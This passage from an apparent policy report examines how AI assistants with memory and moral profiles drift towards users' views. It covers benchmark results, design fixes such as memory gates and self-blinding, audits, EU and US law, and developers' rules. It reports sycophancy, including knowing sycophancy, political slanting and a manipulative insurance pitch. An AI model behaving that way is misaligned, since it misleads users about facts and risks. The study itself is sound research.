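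*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drawback with other methods. One part of the benchmark tests whether a model sides with the user in moral and social dilemmas regardless of the circumstances, and a score of 100 means it fully resists doing so. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 without memory and between 43.4 and 51.0 with four kinds of memory. Five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model answers improved results on the whole benchmark by up to 20.0 percent, but the methods with the largest gains also lowered scores on a memory test by up to 8.5 percent. None restored the assistants to their level without memory.

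Deciding from the question alone whether to fetch memories isn't enough either. The models that Wang and colleagues tested with earlier conversations already had a router that did this, but their answers still drifted towards the user's preferences. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests a wider set of choices, in which an assistant may need to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for testing filters on both what enters memory and what comes out, and for measuring how much useful personalization remains.

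### Two questions about a vaccine

Suppose a man's profile ranks purity and tradition highest, and his assistant has stored a remark he once made that vaccines are unnatural. He asks whether the measles vaccine is safe for his daughter. The answer doesn't depend on his values, so the gate should withhold both the profile and the remark. If the assistant had them, it might focus on ingredients and rare side effects because he worries about them, and give him a false idea of the risk even if everything it said was true.

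However, the gate shouldn't withhold everything. If the assistant remembers that the girl has an immune disorder, it needs to use that fact, because the measles vaccine contains a weakened live virus. A filter based on relevance would let through both the medical record and the remark. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier might also open the gate, since a question about a child's safety involves security, one of Schwartz's values. A better rule would sort memories by kind. For a factual question, it would let through facts about the user's circumstances but not opinions or moral scores.

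Next he asks how to discuss the vaccination with his mother, who is religious and opposes it. Here his profile is useful, because if he thinks a son owes his mother respect, he may want to talk to her before the appointment. But the profile doesn't describe her, and her religion is weak evidence of why she objects. She may dislike how some vaccines were developed, distrust the health authorities, or have known a child who fell ill. The assistant should suggest that he ask her.

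The second answer will probably also mention the vaccine's safety, and its safety claims should match those in the first answer. A gate that opens or closes for a whole question can't guarantee this. The assistant could write the factual part without the profile, then add the advice in a separate step that isn't allowed to change the facts. None of the experiments described here has tested this design.

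The gate may be less necessary for plain factual questions than it seems. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models on difficult exam questions and found that, for eight of them, describing the user made no significant difference to how often the model accepted the user's wrong answer. Bensal and colleagues found little memory-driven sycophancy on science and medicine but a great deal on moral dilemmas. A gate that withholds the profile only for factual questions would therefore leave it in use where it seems to do the most harm. Withholding it for moral questions too would prevent that harm but also remove most of the benefit.

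### Self-blinding

A gate also can't remove what the user puts into the question. If the man writes that his family believes in keeping the body pure and then asks whether the vaccine is safe, his view is still in the assistant's input. Self-blinding deals with this by having the model send a rewritten question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of itself. The model reads the copy's answer before replying to the user.

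Christian and Mazor tested whether models favor the user in 60 disputes, such as quarrels between flatmates or over an inheritance. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts and asked the model to side with "You" or "Them", and the researchers swapped which party was the user. For GPT-4.1, the swap moved the verdict by an average of 9.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise one party's chance of winning from about 1 percent to 99 percent. Instructions were a poor remedy here too, since telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user.

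For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". When GPT-4.1 saw the copy's verdict, it followed that verdict 79 percent of the time, and its bias towards the user fell much further than it did with any instruction alone. Some bias remained, because the model followed verdicts in the user's favour more often (83 percent) than verdicts against the user (76 percent). Christian and Mazor regard this as knowing sycophancy, since the model had seen the unbiased answer. A developer could avoid the problem by showing users the blinded verdict directly.

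In these tests, the researchers wrote the blinded questions. On their own, the models rarely consulted a copy to overcome sycophancy, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. Each consultation also uses extra computing and makes the user wait longer.

The experiment was an easier test than ordinary use, because the model had both sides of the story. A user who describes a quarrel usually gives only one side, and hiding who is speaking doesn't supply the other. Blinding also removes the moral profile along with the bias, so the blinded copy answers from the model's default morality. Blinding therefore works better for questions about facts or about who behaved badly than for questions about what this user should do. In the case of the friend at work, the blinded copy could judge whether the claims are fraudulent and assess the risks of staying silent, and the assistant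 could then use the profile to advise the user on how to approach her.

### Answers that set out several moral positions

Another option is to give every user the main reasonable answers to a contested question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window. In the expense claims case, the assistant might explain why one person would report the friend at once, why another would first give her a chance to repay the money, and how each would respond to the other.

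Presenting the case for a range of moral values addresses moral echo chambers most directly, because the user also hears arguments for values they rank low. It requires no profile, so it can't stereotype anyone or leak what they believe. Dynamic Moral Profiling brought models' judgements closer to people's, but its test did not measure whether readers become more open to other views.

Presenting several positions doesn't guarantee balance, because an assistant can still give the user's favourite the best arguments. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, most answers slanted by an identity cue still treated both sides as defensible. The format is also wrong for factual questions, where a list of views on vaccine safety would suggest more doubt than there is. For people who want to be told what to do, a reasonable compromise is to recommend one course in the user's terms, then give the strongest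 reason someone with other values would have for rejecting it. This adds a sentence or two and would be easy to test, but none of the experiments described here has tested it.

### Training models to disagree when they should

The designs described so far work around the model's tendency to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose changing that tendency by collecting preferences from more representative groups of people and rebalancing the data before training. Developers would check how often people had rewarded agreement with valid and invalid claims, then give less weight to examples that reward agreement with invalid ones.

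The examples that most need attention may be those in which the user doesn't want to hear disagreement. Across 14 models given no user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2 percent when the user seemed closed to other views and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to them. In the human preference data, the preference for agreeable answers was also stronger when the user seemed closed.

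That study did not test the proposal, since it trained no model on rebalanced data. It did train models against kind-sounding values, which gives some idea of what to expect. Those models agreed inappropriately only about one percentage point less often than models trained with neutral instructions, so penalizing warmth gained little. Rewarding correct disagreement directly might do better, since warmth and agreement are different.

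Such training needs labels for when disagreement is warranted. Such labels are easiest to produce for facts and for conduct that nearly everyone condemns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't sort moral convictions into true and false, and a developer who did so would be training the model to argue for the developer's morality. The training also has to penalize needless objections, or the assistant will contradict users when they are right.

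### Telling users that an answer is tailored

Disclosure is meant to tell users of a personalized assistant that someone else would have received a different answer. Users would soon stop noticing a general label on every reply. A more useful notice would name the value and its effect, for example: "Because you put loyalty first, I suggested talking to her before reporting. If you had put fairness first, I would have suggested reporting before talking to her."

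The assistant could answer once with the user's moral profile and once without, and show a notice that the profile affected its answer only when the recommendations differ. This would double the computing for those questions, but the notice would be based on a real comparison. It shouldn't be based on the model's introspection, since models rarely reveal their assumptions about users when asked. Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, which would take less computing if it worked.

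None of the experiments described here tested the effect of telling users that an answer was tailored to their moral profile. In the closest one, people relied less on a writing assistant after seeing that they did not share its values, which suggests that such information can affect trust. Telling users that advice is tailored could instead increase their trust, because they may take "based on your values" as a sign of quality. A notice also does not change the content of an answer, so it is a poor substitute for the other designs when factual accuracy matters.

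### How an outsider could audit a deployed assistant

An outside auditor can check whether these designs work by swapping profiles, following Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of matching, mismatched and absent profiles. A moral audit should include questions about facts, contested choices and cases where the user is plainly in the wrong.

In the vaccine example, if the gate works, changing the moral profile should change the advice about the mother but not the answer about safety. An assistant that ignores profiles altogether would keep the safety answer the same but fail to adapt the advice.

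In a simple comparison, the auditor needs about 600 answers with the profile and 600 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in inappropriate agreement from 22 to 29 percent, the size of the average effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the number somewhat. People should check a sample of any automatic scores, especially on moral questions.

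Access is the harder problem. An auditor with only an ordinary account can create test users, hold scripted conversations with the assistant until it has built profiles of them, and then ask the test questions. This method tests the product people use, but it is slow, and the auditor can't tell whether two answers differ because of the profile or because the memory system recorded something unexpected. Pulipaka and colleagues instead placed memories directly in the prompt. They had to base that prompt on published extracts of what commercial assistants appear to use, so their results may not apply to the products themselves.

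A proper audit would need the developer to provide:

- test accounts whose profiles the auditor can write, read and reset,
- a model version that stays the same throughout the test,
- a record of which memories reached the model for each answer, and whether a gate withheld any,
- permission to send thousands of automated questions.

The auditor needs neither the model's weights nor any real user's conversations. Bensal and colleagues already did much of this work with the business versions of three memory systems. They added a conversation under a separate test identity, waited for the system to process it, and read back the memories before asking their question. The same access would let an auditor delete a memory and check whether the answers still depend on it.

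## What do the law and developers' own rules allow?

An auditor who finds that an assistant misuses moral profiles needs a rule to hold the developer to. Legislators wrote few laws with such profiles in mind, so the legal limits depend largely on how broadly rules about privacy, political advertising and manipulation apply. Developers' own documents address the subject more directly, but they are voluntary.

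### Does European privacy law cover a moral profile?

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), prohibits processing data that reveal a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The most useful exception for an assistant is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public, but it is unlikely to apply to a private chat.

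Article 9 does not list moral values. It clearly covers a stored note that a user is a Catholic or a socialist, but it is less clear whether it covers a loyalty score. The score could fall under Article 9 as a philosophical belief or because it reveals the user's politics or religion.

The GDPR does not define philosophical beliefs. In a 1982 case about corporal punishment in Scottish schools, the European Court of Human Rights described philosophical convictions as views that reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. By that standard, a user's principled vegetarianism would probably count, and a belief that honesty comes before everything else might. A score summarizing how someone rated six statements about loyalty looks less like a conviction.

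The argument that a score reveals something else rests on case C-184/20, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in August 2022. Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. A spouse's name can disclose the declarant's sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data, because the protection would be ineffective if it did not cover what others can deduce.

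The formal ruling names only sexual orientation, although the question before the Court also mentioned political opinions and trade union membership. The reasoning seems to apply more broadly. Article 9 protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "revealing" more naturally covers inferences. The Court had to argue that "concerning" should be read just as widely. If indirect disclosure counts for sexual orientation, it should count for political opinions too.

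How reliable the deduction has to be is unsettled. A spouse's name leaves little doubt, whereas moral scores are weak evidence of politics. Given the correlations Castilla-Estévez reported, and assuming the five foundations correlate with each other as they did in the Norwegian survey, scores on all five would place someone on the correct side of the political median only about 68 percent of the time. A developer could argue that such a profile reveals very little, but that argument is weaker for the conversations behind the profile, which may contain much better evidence of the user's party.

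In a 2023 case about Meta's data collection (C-252/21), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Showing that the guess was wrong would therefore not help the developer.

A cautious developer would therefore ask European users for explicit consent before inferring their moral profiles. This request is easy to include in a questionnaire but hard to combine with silent inference. Users also cannot consent for other people whose beliefs they mention, such as the religious mother in the vaccine example.

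### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Before publishing the proposal, the Commission removed a draft change to the treatment of sensitive data, according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025). The proposal does contain a new exception to Article 9. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu) describes this exception as covering sensitive data that end up in AI training sets.

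The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council wants more safeguards on the exception, which concerns both developing and operating AI systems. Whether the exception would cover a moral profile will depend on the final wording, since data that enter a training set by accident differ from a profile that software builds deliberately. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 9 still applies.

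The package could also make it harder for users to find out what a company has inferred about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how Uber drivers used their right of access under the GDPR. In 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. A user could make a similar request for their moral profile, but the proposal would give companies broader grounds to refuse if they could argue that the request served a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for a dispute.

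### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising (2024/900), most of which has applied since October 2025, is stricter than the GDPR but much narrower. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising must have collected the data from the person concerned and have that person's explicit and separate consent. Even with consent, the regulation forbids profiling based on the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. If a moral profile reveals political opinions, a campaign therefore can't use it to target online advertisements.

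The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote or legislation, normally in return for payment. It would probably apply if a European party ran the chatbot that tells conservatives that uninsured people spread disease. A message written for one person's values and shown only to that person looks like targeting, though a conversation is an unusual kind of advertisement. An assistant that slants an ordinary answer towards a user's politics has no sponsor, so the regulation doesn't cover the slant that Fu and colleagues measured.

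### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a separate regulation left those bans unchanged in July 2026. The regulation added bans on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

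The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) divide the manipulation ban into four conditions. The ban applies only if all four hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The table applies these conditions to the budgeting app that uses a man's devotion to his family to sell him expensive life insurance.

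| Condition | The insurance pitch |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses the AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, since it relies on guilt and hides the commission |
| The technique appreciably impairs an informed decision, and the person decides differently as a result | Perhaps, if he would have refused after learning of the commission |
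| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful for one overpriced policy, more likely if it puts him in debt |

The Commission wants authorities to interpret these bans narrowly because the bans carry the law's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it also cites a general-purpose chatbot as an example of a system that might manipulate people, and expects developers to build in safeguards before releasing one.

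A company can break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that harmful effects are enough, unless they are incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The law resembles Klenk's account of manipulation in this respect.

Open appeals to a user's values are mostly safe legally. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission counts personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms as lawful persuasion. Explaining the expense rule in terms of loyalty should therefore be lawful if the assistant tells the user that it is doing so.

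The ban gives much less protection against moral or political persuasion. The Commission accepts that subliminal techniques can influence how people form values and opinions as well as what they decide. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harms that count are physical, psychological and financial, and a changed opinion about health care is none of these. The Forum also says that political targeting, for example, could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. Months of one-sided moral advice would also be hard to bring under the ban, although the Commission does consider cumulative effects.

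Three other parts of Article 5 come close to moral profiles:

- The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A strong sense of loyalty is none of these, though the ban might apply if an app exploited it in a confused elderly user.
- The ban on inferring political opinions or religious and philosophical beliefs applies only to systems that categorize people by biometric data, such as their faces. Inferring the same things from typed messages falls outside it.
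- The ban on social scoring could apply if a company rated users' morals over time and a landlord then turned people away because of their scores.

Other EU laws still apply to conduct that the AI Act permits. The directive on unfair commercial practices may be more useful for the insurance pitch, because it requires only that a practice be likely to distort an average consumer's decision, without proof of significant harm. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average-consumer test is awkward to apply to a message written for one man.

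The July 2026 regulation also helps developers check for stereotyping. The new Article 4a lets them process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, if synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards. A developer might use this provision to check whether religious users get worse answers than others, but it would first have to show that testing with scripted users was not enough.

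### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California, Virginia and Colorado have state laws that list religious beliefs as sensitive data, and California's list also includes philosophical beliefs. None of the three lists includes political opinions, which are among the data European law protects most strongly. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company processes sensitive data, while California lets people limit how companies use it.

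Colorado's rules explicitly treat an inference about someone's religion as sensitive and generally require consent for it. An assistant that inferred from a user's talk of purity that she was an evangelical Christian would usually need her consent, but the same rule wouldn't require consent to infer that she was a conservative.

California offers more help to users who want to know what a company has inferred about them. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions and attitudes, which is close to a description of a moral profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must generally disclose such inferences on request, even those they generated internally.

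The chatbot laws that states passed in 2025 mostly address dangers other than manipulation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human where users might be misled, and requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Utah's HB 452 is more relevant to manipulation because it bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a user types to choose or tailor advertisements, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. It would not stop the insurance pitch, since a budgeting app is not a mental health chatbot, but a similar rule for all assistants could if the pitch counted as advertising.

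A July 2025 federal executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It covers government purchasing and doesn't limit what a company may infer about its users.

### What developers promise

Developers' rules matter more in practice than the law because they shape how an assistant answers every user. Timoneda notes that writing these rules means deciding which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve consideration, and how to treat users whose views conflict with the system's answers.

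Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, an assistant should present the significant views on a contested question fairly. It may sympathize with a user's stance but should not change its own just to agree, and the facts it gives should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It also should not help manipulate the political views of particular individuals or groups. These rules are consistent with the position that an assistant may adapt its tone but not its facts.

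Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly calls for balanced information on contested questions. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. The constitution rejects sycophancy and permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only where they are accurate and relevant. It also considers it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. The open explanation of the expense rule passes that test, unlike the insurance pitch.

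The principles in these two documents don't settle whether an assistant should give different recommendations about the same friend to a user who values loyalty and a user who values fairness.

Other developers have published less detailed commitments. In guidelines for its Gemini app, first published in 2024, Google favours a balanced account of several viewpoints unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to explain both sides of contentious issues without favouring either. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, and in its July 2025 prompt it instructed Grok to use sources representing all parties on controversial subjects. xAI also reported tests for sycophancy and political bias in its August 2025 model card for Grok 4.

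Developers' promises about memory are vaguer. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said it was steering the system away from remembering sensitive information unprompted. Google said in January 2026 that Gemini would try not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive data. Both companies gave health as their example, so it is unclear whether these promises cover a user's moral values.

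Meta was more specific about advertising. In October 2025, it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize content and ads, but would not use conversations about religion, politics, philosophical beliefs and several other subjects to show them ads. The list closely resembles the one in Article 9. However, the promise doesn't limit how the assistant itself adapts to a user's beliefs.

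The Future of Privacy Forum recommends setting retention periods and stricter defaults for sensitive data, and testing whether a chatbot attributes religion or political views to its users. It also advises companies to decide in advance who may obtain such profiles, because the police and other outsiders may want them.

Models' behaviour does not always match these commitments. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 moved its position on abortion towards the user's, and Claude answered strong conservatives far more often than strong liberals.

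The developers' published tests could easily miss such patterns. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different political slants, and Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both methods vary the wording of a request, so they can't show whether the assistant answers the same request differently depending on what it knows about the user.
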